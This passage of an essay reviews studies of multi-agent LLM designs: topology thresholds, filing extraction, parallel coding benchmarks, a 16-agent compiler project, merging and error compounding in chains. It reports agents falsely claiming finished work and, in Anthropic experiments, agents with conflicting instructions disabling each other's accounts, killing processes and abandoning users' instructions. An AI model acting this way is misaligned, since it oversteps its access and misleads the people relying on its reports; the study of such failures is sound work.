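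A harder test is to pick one team in advance, as a builder must. The lead-agent team beat the single agent in five of the nine combinations below the threshold, tied in two and lost in two. It lost in all seven at or above the threshold. The 45% threshold is therefore better at predicting when a lead agent won't help than when one will. Luck in the single-agent runs may explain part of this pattern, because a lucky run both raises the baseline and makes the team look worse by comparison.

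The statistical evidence for the threshold effect is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call the effect their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single-agent baseline stays significant under two stricter tests. That coefficient is positive and shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. The threshold depends instead on the −0.236 coefficient, which measures how the effect of adding agents changes with the baseline. Its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.084 after a correction for testing 19 effects, and to 0.105 after an adjustment for having only six benchmarks, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

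### What the equation can predict

Kim and colleagues measure the equation's accuracy by cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains in configurations left out of the fitting. A simple version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Adding overhead, error amplification, other coordination measures, the single-agent baseline and nine selected interactions between predictors raises it to 0.373. That gain is much smaller than the standard deviation between test rounds, which is 0.170. The full version also scores worse than the simple one on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra terms.

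Error amplification wasn't a significant predictor once the equation included the other measures (p = 0.66), but this doesn't prove that it is unimportant. The paper describes each coordination measure as constant within an architecture. Data from five architectures can separate the effects of at most four such measures, and the equation contains at least six, counting the number of agents. The individual coefficients for overhead, redundancy and amplification therefore have no clear meaning.

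Kim and colleagues report that the equation picks the best architecture 87% of the time, but they tested it on left-out configurations from the same six benchmarks. On those configurations, random choice gets 20% and a rule based only on the model's ability gets 54%. The paper doesn't report how well a builder would do by choosing whichever architecture did best on similar past work.

The equation did worse with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It selected the hybrid team for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but the hybrid was never the best. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored 39%, below the single agent's 45%. Teams with a lead agent or a debate did best each time, at 48% to 50%. For an unfamiliar kind of task, a small trial is a better guide than this equation.

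### Is an equal budget a fair comparison?

A shared budget leaves each agent less room to think. If three subagents and a lead split 4,800 tokens evenly, each gets 1,200, and their messages have to come out of that. Kim and colleagues think this is why teams did so badly on PlanCraft, where keeping track of the state and the constraints used up most of the tokens before the agents could communicate. From the number of turns T taken by teams of n agents, they fitted the formula

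T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as for one. They conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But when they tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit doesn't hold for every model.

It's also unclear how closely the budgets matched. A single agent could take ten steps, while three debaters could take 27 in total. Judging by the reported success per thousand tokens, teams used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens as single agents, so the matching may have covered only part of what the agents read and wrote. If so, the teams' average result is worse than it looks, because they needed more tokens to reach about the same score.

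Comparing a team with a single agent at an equal budget is the right way to test whether dividing the work makes better use of the same tokens, but it doesn't show whether a larger budget would be worth paying for. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also small, which probably puts teams at a disadvantage. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent's lead nearly disappeared at a higher cap on thinking tokens. The fairest design would compare both setups at several equal budgets, including one large enough that neither runs out.

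### Ten thousand financial filings

Two smaller studies each vary the topology on a single kind of work. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026) had agents extract 25 facts, such as net income and the chief executive's pay, from 10,000 filings with the US securities regulator. They compared a chain, parallel extractors with a merging agent, a lead agent, and a loop in which one agent checks the results and another corrects them. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The designs ranked in the same order by F1 with four other models.

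| Design | F1 | Filings with all 25 facts right | Median seconds | Cost per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 64.8% | 38.7 | $0.187 |
| Parallel with merge | 0.914 | 67.2% | 21.3 | $0.221 |
| Lead agent | 0.929 | 71.8% | 46.2 | $0.261 |
| Correction loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | 74.1 | $0.430 |

As in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, the lead agent did better than plain parallel work, though by a much smaller margin. The lead sent a fact back for another attempt when the extractor's confidence was below 0.85. Without these retries, its F1 fell to 0.908, below the parallel design's, so the reason for its advantage is clearer here. The advantage came from rechecking doubtful facts, which a parallel team could probably also do after its merge. Kulkarni and Kulkarni didn't test a single agent, so the study can't show whether any of the four teams was worth using.

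On fixed hardware, the correction loop was the best design at 1,000 filings a day but the worst at 100,000, with an F1 of 0.871, because time limits cut its corrections short. The parallel design was the best at that higher volume, with an F1 of 0.898. A builder should therefore test at the volume the system will have to handle.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, an optimized lead-agent design recovers 89% of the correction loop's gain over the chain at 1.15 times the chain's cost. In the results, that design has an F1 of 0.924 and costs $0.148 per filing, which is about half the gain at 0.79 times the cost. The reported costs are also too low for the token counts. At the stated price of $3 per million, the chain's 142,340 input tokens alone would cost $0.43. All four costs are too low by a factor of about 2.5, so the ratios between them are still usable.

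### Unit tests and a lead that withheld the analysis

*An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), compared a single agent, a chain and a lead-agent team on writing unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. All three used Claude Sonnet 4 and were run three times each on 30 programming problems. A run succeeded only if all the tests it produced passed on correct code, so one wrong expected value made it fail.

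| Arrangement | Successful runs | Median seconds | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.1% | 35 | $0.083 |
| Chain: planner, coder, tester | 92.2% | 42 | $0.089 |
| Lead agent with analyst and writer | 54.4% | 142 | $0.308 |

One problem is to decide whether a third string can be made by interleaving two others. The single agent wrongly expected that "aaa" and "bbb" couldn't produce "ababab". It corrected this when it retried but made new mistakes elsewhere, and only one of its three runs succeeded. In the chain, the planner worked out the expected answers before the coder wrote any tests, and the team succeeded on its first attempt with less than half the tokens.

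The lead-agent team failed all three runs of this problem. Its analyst had worked out the answers correctly, but the lead never passed that analysis on to the writer. When the writer's tests failed, the lead asked the analyst to analyse the same cases again. Agha and Miqdad found this pattern in 10 of the 22 lead-agent runs they read closely. Because the fault lies in the handoff, the 54.4% reflects one lead's poor sharing of information more than what a lead agent can achieve.

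As in Kim and colleagues' results, a lead agent hurt performance on step-by-step work that a single agent already did well. The chain, however, gained 11 points from a baseline of 81%, far above the 45% threshold, which Kim and colleagues derived without testing a chain. This gain is only moderately certain because Agha and Miqdad used 30 problems and one model. They also didn't test a single agent told to work out the expected answers first, so the plan may have helped more than the division of labour.

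### A strong single agent against five topologies

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* adds a comparison on closed questions, function calls and programming problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with cost in millions of price-weighted tokens.

| Arrangement | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.7 | 31.5 |
| One agent, automatically improved prompt | 68.3 | 30.7 |
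| Independent answers, mechanical rule | 66.4 | 111.2 |
| Chain of answers and critiques | 66.8 | 144.7 |
| Two rounds of debate | 67.0 | 239.8 |
| Three specialists and a summarizer | 68.2 | 184.6 |
| Roles chosen one at a time | 70.1 | 134.1 |

Three of the four fixed topologies finished within 0.3 points of the plain single agent, at 3.5 to 7.6 times the cost. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams gain nothing on average. The fourth, which has a summarizer, beat the single agent overall only because of HotpotQA, where it scored 61.6 and the single agent scored 52.6. Asking the single agent to reason step by step raised its HotpotQA score to 61.0.

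Two other results agree with Kim and colleagues. The summarizer did better than the mechanical rule for all five models in the study, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, so comparing parallel answers helped each time. The results of debate depended heavily on the model. Debate scored 9 points lower than independent answers with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 0.6 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Choosing roles one at a time gave the best result. It scored 1.8 points higher than the single agent with an improved prompt, but cost more than four times as much. With a maximum of five steps, this design is essentially a chain that can skip or repeat roles.

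### Mixing strong and weak models

A common way to save money is to give a strong lead agent cheaper subagents. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, and also tested a cheaper lead agent with strong subagents.

| Model family | Strong lead, weak subagents | Weak lead, strong subagents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

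Strong subagents did better in all three families, although differences of 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks could be due to chance. It isn't clear whether mixing strong and weak models beats using the strong model throughout, because the paper compares the mixed team's 42% with two different scores for an all-strong Claude team, 32% in one place and 43% in another. Against the second set of baselines, mixed teams with a lead scored 12.6 points lower on average, while mixed debates scored 2 points higher.

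Mixing models worked better when they were assigned according to the difficulty of the work. In the financial filings, Kulkarni and Kulkarni had the lead send simple facts to the cheap model Mixtral and complex ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which halved the cost and lowered F1 from 0.929 to 0.912. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* uses a method called UniMASO to search for prompts and models together. Its mixed team cost 30.9, about the same as a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, and averaged 70.4, which was 2.1 points more than the single agent with an improved prompt. Most of the gain came from mathematics, and the mixed team did worse on programming.

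The search mainly used stronger models for reasoning and verification, and cheaper ones for formatting and summarizing. When it chose all the prompts first and the models afterwards, the average fell to 66.4 and the cost doubled, so changing the model in a finished team usually means revising the prompts too. A builder who plans to pair a strong lead with cheap subagents should also test a cheap lead with strong subagents, especially if the subagents do most of the reasoning.

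## Running subtasks in parallel and merging the results

After choosing a parallel topology, a builder still has to decide what information each agent gets, where it works, when it stops and how its output is merged with the others'. Failures often appear only at the merge, but they start earlier, when two agents make incompatible decisions and neither detects the conflict.

### A parallel run from briefing to merge

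In Yu's parallel topology, each agent Aᵢ gets a description dᵢ of its own subtask and a small context that every agent shares:

outputᵢ = Aᵢ(dᵢ, global context)

An agent has to guess anything that neither input contains. For the three suppliers, a careful run has five steps:

1. Write the shared context. Every agent gets the company's request, the criteria, the price format and a note of which agent is researching which supplier.
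2. Give each agent a separate workspace, such as its own folder. For code, this usually means a separate copy of the project in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.
3. Set a stopping rule. An agent finishes when its report fills every field of a template, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. An agent that hits the limit reports what is missing.
4. Collect the reports and check each one against the template. An incomplete report goes back to its agent before the merge.
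5. Merge the reports and test the result as a whole.

The merge can't start until the slowest agent finishes, so one agent without a limit on its actions can hold up the whole team. A generous limit may not improve results much. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) allowed each coding agent 100 actions and reported no improvement from a higher limit.

### Dividing a task or sampling it several times

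Several agents can also run in parallel on the same task, with a vote or a judge picking one answer. This is called sampling. It can make the answer more reliable but, unlike dividing the task, it can't shorten the wait. Disagreement between sampled outputs is a warning, whereas the outputs of a divided task should differ because each covers a different part. Sampling recovered most of AdaptOrch's gain for about the same number of tokens, so a builder who wants accuracy and doesn't mind waiting should probably try sampling first.

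An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) falls between the two. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where in the code to look.

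With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. The group with the forum found 266 using 27 million, or about 10 per million, but roughly half of these were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core directories, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

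Much of the group's lead therefore came from its freedom to search elsewhere. The agents also specialized and built their own tools, so they divided the task themselves. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both runs, so it makes sense to use both methods when missing a vulnerability could do serious harm.

### Cognition's case against parallel writing

The best-known argument against parallel agents comes from Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. He published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025 and explains the argument in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and pipes, and another draws the bird. Even if both follow their instructions, the first might produce something that looks like Mario's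 world and the second a bird from a different game.

Yan argues that actions carry implicit decisions, for example about style or which programming interface to use. He recommends giving subagents everything the main agent has seen and done, including the files it read and the answers it received. But this context can't include decisions that other agents are making at the same moment. He therefore prefers agents that work one after another, each with full knowledge of the earlier work. He accepts subagents that only read, such as those that search a project for a file and report back.

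The game is an easy case, because a builder could put the art style and the size of the bird in the shared context. Yan's point is stronger for long projects, where nobody can list every such decision in advance. When the problem occurs, each part typically passes its own checks, but the parts use different formats or assumptions. As with the suppliers' prices, the builder can settle the decision early or leave it to one agent. It also helps if each agent lists its assumptions, so that the merging step can compare them.

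Cognition later narrowed its position in a follow-up by Yan, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, announced on 22 April 2026 (Cognition, 2026). According to the summary on its blog, a narrower class of systems now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time changes the code.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the main example, a review agent that starts without the coding agent's context. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes), and 58% of those bugs are severe. Cognition thinks it does better partly because its context is short and it has to work out the code's purpose from the code itself. A reviewer may therefore be an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything, though an agent building a part that must fit another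 agent's work still needs to know that agent's decisions.

Cognition still rejects teams in which agents negotiate freely. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan recalls giving Devins a tool for messaging any other Devin, with chaotic results. The setup that works best day to day has one Devin hand out fairly isolated pieces of work to others, each on its own machine. The others write code in parallel, so the single-threaded rule can't apply to a whole project. It seems to mean one writer for each closely connected piece of work, which is similar to the grouping step in the rule that follows every arrow.

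### Two agents changing the same code

Two benchmarks test Yan's concern directly. For *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents work in separate containers, adding different features to the same starting code, and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and run the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent implementing both features.

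On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds a feature, part of this fall is unavoidable, because more features have to work. But if features passed or failed independently, success would fall from 68.6% with two agents to only about 57% with three and 47% with four.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. Messaging made merge conflicts less common but had no significant effect on success. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more files and line numbers. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could coordinate where to edit but often not what to build. In one failed run, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

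The researchers also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had explained its plan clearly, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't see into its container, so it couldn't verify the claim. Khatua and colleagues suggest making such promises checkable, for example by pasting the exact function signature (its name, inputs and output) into the message and running an integration check before either agent declares the work finished.

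*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 155 pairs of requests. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. One agent might write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other's code expects a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, both changes need the same piece of code, as when each adds a new option at the same position in a command. Every pair has a solution that satisfies both requests.

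| Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right topics, but some read messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

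These results are close to a worst case for a builder who divides a single task. The benchmark's requests come from two developers who don't know about each other, and it includes only pairs of requests that need close coordination. A builder knows both halves of the task and can specify the interface between them in both sets of instructions.

A related failure is the stale view, in which an agent works from a copy of the project that another agent has since changed. Typically, each agent's changes pass the tests alone but fail once they are combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) measures this failure by comparing ordinary parallel agents with agents that can see each other's completed changes. The benchmark's hidden tests check for wrong behaviour after a merge that had no textual conflicts. Fetching the other agents' finished changes before the last round of tests catches many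 such errors, but it can't catch errors caused by changes that another agent is still writing.

### Sixteen agents and one C compiler

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux. Carlini doesn't report a single-agent run with the same model and budget, so the project doesn't show that a team was necessary. It does show in unusual detail when work split among agents stops being parallel.

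Carlini used no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own container on a copy of the project and shared its changes through git, a program that tracks versions of code and merges them. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back the result and deleted its claim. A loop then started a new session with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes for the next session.

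This worked well while the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once it passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling different small open-source programs. They then tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large job, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The claim files couldn't prevent this, because all the agents had the same next task.

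Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to make the agents' work independent again. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it broke, the test program could switch more of those files to GCC to narrow the search. With this test, different agents found different bugs.

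For example, suppose 20 files trigger bugs, and each agent compiles a random 5% of all files with the new compiler. Each agent's sample will include one of the 20 on average, but two agents have only about a 5% chance of having the same one in their samples. The method misses bugs that appear only when two particular files are both compiled with the new compiler, so Carlini needed a further search to find those pairs.

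Duplicate code also built up over time. The agents often wrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to find and combine duplicates. Cognition had the same problem when it tried building whole products without code review. Yan told Latent Space that after about two weeks, a single button might exist in ten different places. Claims prevent two agents from starting the same named task, but they don't stop an agent from writing a helper function that another agent wrote last week.

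If fixes keep disappearing or several agents report the same bug, adding agents won't help. The builder has to find a test that gives each agent a different part of the problem, as comparing against GCC did, or give the whole problem to one agent. Using one agent will be more common, because few projects have anything like GCC to compare against.

### Larger groups of peers

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a shared forum and a shared project. It measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on each other's files. In groups of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

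Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. Every group's game was slow and very hard to play, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality. Prescribing roles or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Giving each file one owner is still a sensible default for preventing overwrites. The agents must also agree on how the files will work together, and the pairs of agents in *CooperBench* failed to do this.

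Peers behave much worse when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told each of three agents to convert the same Python program to a different language, without mentioning the other two agents. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

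Even if conflicting agents reach a truce, their users may not get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers dropped their own instructions. A file that keeps changing back, or a process that keeps stopping for no apparent reason, may be an early sign of a conflict. A builder can limit the damage by restricting each agent's write access to its own workspace and telling agents to report incompatible instructions to a person.

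### Errors that a vote can't remove

Voting works best when agents make different mistakes. If five agents each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five agents each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions that a single agent usually gets wrong. If all five agents always give the same answer, the vote has no effect and the company still pays for five runs.

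Agents running on the same model often behave very similarly. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their git branch (a separate line of changes) "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to build anything impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of project and then hit similar problems. Similar agents can also overload a shared resource. In one run with a job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

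Discussion before the vote doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that would have changed the decision was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

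A unanimous vote is weak evidence when the agents share a model and a prompt, because they may all make the same errors. Varying the models or the starting material can make errors less similar, though models with similar training may still share many of them. Checking a sample of unanimous answers against a reliable source is more informative than the vote itself. If the facts are spread among the agents, each agent should first list all the facts it has, and one agent should then decide from the combined list.

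### Four ways to merge

Concatenation places the outputs one after another. It takes little compute and loses nothing, and it is good enough for unrelated outputs such as a shopping list and an invitation. However, it can't resolve contradictions or remove duplicates.

Voting requires several answers to the same question, so it suits sampling. It can't merge three reports on three different suppliers, but a builder could use it within a subtask by having three agents look up the same price.

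In synthesis, an agent reads all the outputs and writes one result. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, a summarizer did better than a mechanical rule with every model. But the agent may hide a contradiction or drop a fact that only one report mentions. A builder can ask it to list every disagreement before writing and to check the original source for each one. Even a very good summarizer has to guess the unit of a price if the reports leave it out.

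*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference identified in older research on merging software: textual, syntactic, build and semantic. Each needs its own check. Git detects textual conflicts, where two changes touch the same lines. A parser finds merged files that are no longer valid code. A build shows whether the parts fit together into a program, and only tests, which run the merged program, can show whether it behaves correctly. With 16 changes, there are 120 pairs that could interfere, so the paper also uses the project's version history to decide which checks to run first.

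For the paired requests, Mediratta and colleagues compared three ways of merging the two agents' code.

| Merge, Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated changes | 10% | 51% |
| Git merge | 14% | 54% |
| Merge by a model | 16% | 54% |
| Best of the three | 16% | 57% |

The contradictory pairs put mechanical merging at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only pairs whose reference solutions fail when concatenated or merged with git. Still, a better merge recovers little once two agents have built incompatible parts. Changing the merge moved the scores by at most 6 points, while giving one agent both requests added 46 and 29 points.

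Tests helped much more in the same study. When the single agent could debug with the tests, its score rose from 62% to 98% on contradictory pairs and from 86% to 100% on complementary ones. This is a best case, because the same tests decided the score. If tests are incomplete, agents may pass them and still get the task wrong, which is why Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones until he added automatic checks to block such changes.

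### Testing AdaptOrch's merging protocol

Yu's merging protocol combines synthesis with a similarity check. For k outputs, it calculates a consistency score:

CS = average of sim(oᵢ ∩ oⱼ, oᵢ ∪ oⱼ) over all pairs of outputs

The function sim compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the score reaches a threshold, an agent merges the outputs. If the score is below the threshold, an arbiter agent resolves the conflicts and the protocol scores the result again. If the new score is also too low, the protocol adds 0.2 to the coupling and chooses a new topology.

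AdaptOrch lost 5.5 points when it merged results by plain concatenation, the largest loss in the experiment apart from the 9.8 points lost by not dividing the task at all. This doesn't show that the similarity score helps, because the change also removed the merging agent and the arbiter. Switching off only the retries lost 1.6 points, and much of the rest may simply come from no longer having a model write the final answer. Concatenation is also a weak alternative for a bug fix, since joining a list of files, some notes and a patch doesn't produce a working patch. To measure the score's effect, the experiment would also need to test a merging agent without any score.

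Yu acknowledges that the score measures similarity and not logical consistency, which is a basic problem when work is divided. A shopping list and an invitation have little in common, so a clean division gets a low score and may trigger a needless retry. Two reports that put the same part at €4 and €40 use almost the same words, so they will probably score high even though they contradict each other. The definition limits the comparison to "shared output dimensions", which might help, but the paper doesn't explain how to find them.

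The second check can't work as printed. The formula averages over pairs of outputs, but the arbiter returns only one output, so the score would be zero divided by zero.

Yu also claims to prove that the retries stop after at most five rounds. In the proof, each retry raises the coupling until it passes 0.6, which sends the task to a lead agent that settles everything. But the routing rule uses a lead agent only for tasks with more than five subtasks, and the dinner has four. If both of its arrows have a coupling of 0.7, the rule chooses layered stages, and it does so again on every retry, however high the coupling rises. A task without arrows goes back to the parallel topology whatever its coupling.

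The gap covers the paper's typical case, since Yu's prompt for bug fixes suggests four subtasks and his worked example uses five. Larger tasks are also at risk, because only a sequential team's output skips the similarity check in the printed procedure, so a lead agent's result could also fail it. Yu reports that 94% of tasks finished within two rounds, which suggests that either long loops were rare or the program has a limit that the paper doesn't mention.

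A builder can keep the merging agent and replace the rest. Software can check that each output has the required fields and units, and compare values wherever two outputs report the same fact, instead of scoring similarity. For code, it can run the tests. Limiting retries to one or two ensures that the process ends, whatever the size of the task. If the conflict remains, both outputs go to a single agent or a person to resolve.

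## Running subtasks in sequence or in layered stages

When agents work in parallel, their decisions often conflict, and the conflicts appear only when their work is merged. In a chain or a layered team, later agents start from finished work, so they have to guess less. But an early mistake can spread to every later step, details get lost when one agent hands work to another, and agents spend more time waiting.

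### A sequential run from first step to last

A careful sequential run repeats four actions for every subtask:

1. Pick a subtask whose inputs all exist.
2. Give its agent the original request, its own instructions and the outputs it depends on.
3. Check the result before anyone uses it. If it fails, send it back to the same agent, which still has the context.
4. Save the result and the full log, then write the handoff for the next agent.

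In Yu's version, agent Aᵢ receives the description dᵢ of its subtask, the shared context, and the outputs of the subtasks with an arrow into its own:

outputᵢ = Aᵢ(dᵢ, global context, outputs of direct predecessors)

Yu describes this as the accumulated context of all predecessors, but the formula includes only the direct ones. In the supplier task, the agent writing the recommendation would get the comparison without the three reports it was based on. If the comparison left out a warranty exclusion, that agent couldn't recover it. Saving every output in a shared folder and telling each agent what is there fixes this with little extra work.

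One agent can do a sequence of steps in a single context, and on the crafting game PlanCraft that worked better than any team. Splitting the work among several agents makes sense when the steps need separate contexts.

### How errors compound

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is

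P = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A check that catches and repairs four errors in five cuts the failure rate per step from 5% to 1%:

P = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The same assumptions give the number of steps H that a chain can have before its success rate falls to s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

If each step in a chain succeeds 95% of the time, the chain can have up to 13 steps and still succeed more than half the time. At 99% per step, it can have up to 68. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy allow much longer tasks.

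Catching an error is only useful if the retry works. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, write the failure rate after a check and one retry as

e′ = e(1 − q) + e × q × r

where e is the original failure rate, q the share of errors the check catches and r the chance that the retry fails too. With r at zero, this gives the 1% above. If the retry fails half the time, which is plausible on a step the agent finds hard, e′ is 3% and the ten-step job succeeds only 74% of the time. The formula also assumes that the check never spoils correct work.

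*LEAD* (2026) reports that errors on long puzzles and algorithmic tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. In a ten-step job where nine steps always work and one works half the time, the steps average 95% success. The job succeeds only 50% of the time, compared with about 60% if every step had a 95% success rate. A check that repairs four in five errors on the hard step raises the job's success rate to 90%, while checks on the other nine add nothing. The logs of the single-agent baseline show where the hard steps are.

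Errors can also cluster on hard jobs. If steps are 99% reliable in half the jobs and 91% reliable in the other half, the average is again 95%, but about 65% of the jobs succeed. The 60% figure is therefore a rough guide that can be too high or too low.

### Errors that later steps repeat or repair

The calculation also assumes that later steps never correct earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Whether they can do so depends partly on what the earlier steps pass to them.

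Anchan and Sen had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, keep an account's running balance through up to 100 transactions. A new agent took over every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Some transactions were fees, charged as a percentage of the current balance. The agents got 7% of the fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance before the fee was right, they failed only about 5% of the time, early or late, so most of the later errors came from applying the percentage to a wrong balance. A new agent couldn't recalculate the balance from the start because the note held only the last twelve transactions.

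Faulty code is easier to repair, because a new agent can run it. In one of Lyu and colleagues' long runs, the main agent was rebuilding solar, a compiler, and added two input checks that rejected valid programs. In half an hour, 160 tests that had passed began to fail, and 157 of them were still failing when the run ended. The agent kept testing with stored one-line programs, which never triggered either fault. Lyu and colleagues then gave the broken code to four new sessions, two with subagents and two without. All four wrote longer test programs, ran into the first fault within 4 to 38 minutes and fixed it, and later fixed the second.

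A handoff should therefore include a way to check its most important values. For the account, that could be the full transaction file and a script that adds up the transactions. For the supplier comparison, it could be the page where each price appears.

### What a summary loses

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives a chain of handoffs. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5 marks per life. The rules of each game can be stated in 300 characters, and models given that statement averaged at least 4.6 marks. In the chain, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history.

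All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, with gains from experience 19% to 48% smaller. With four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the later agents in the chain reached the goal in 57% of lives, compared with 74% for the single agent.

Liu then varied what each agent received. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average over the last four lives on the ten games where it lost most.

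| What the next agent receives | Marks |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Everything, because it is the same agent | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score. Summarizing once lowered it by 0.82 marks, and summarizing earlier summaries lowered it by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. These ten games probably exaggerate the effect, because Liu picked them for their large losses and some of those losses will have been bad luck. Over all 56 games, writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

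An observation that makes no sense after one life may explain a rule after three, but by then the agents have dropped it from their notes. In GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, a correct fact carried over to the next note 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Wrong facts were rare, but agents repeated them in 60% of cases and corrected them in 16%. Agents anchor on an early mistake because they treat a previous agent's guess as established.

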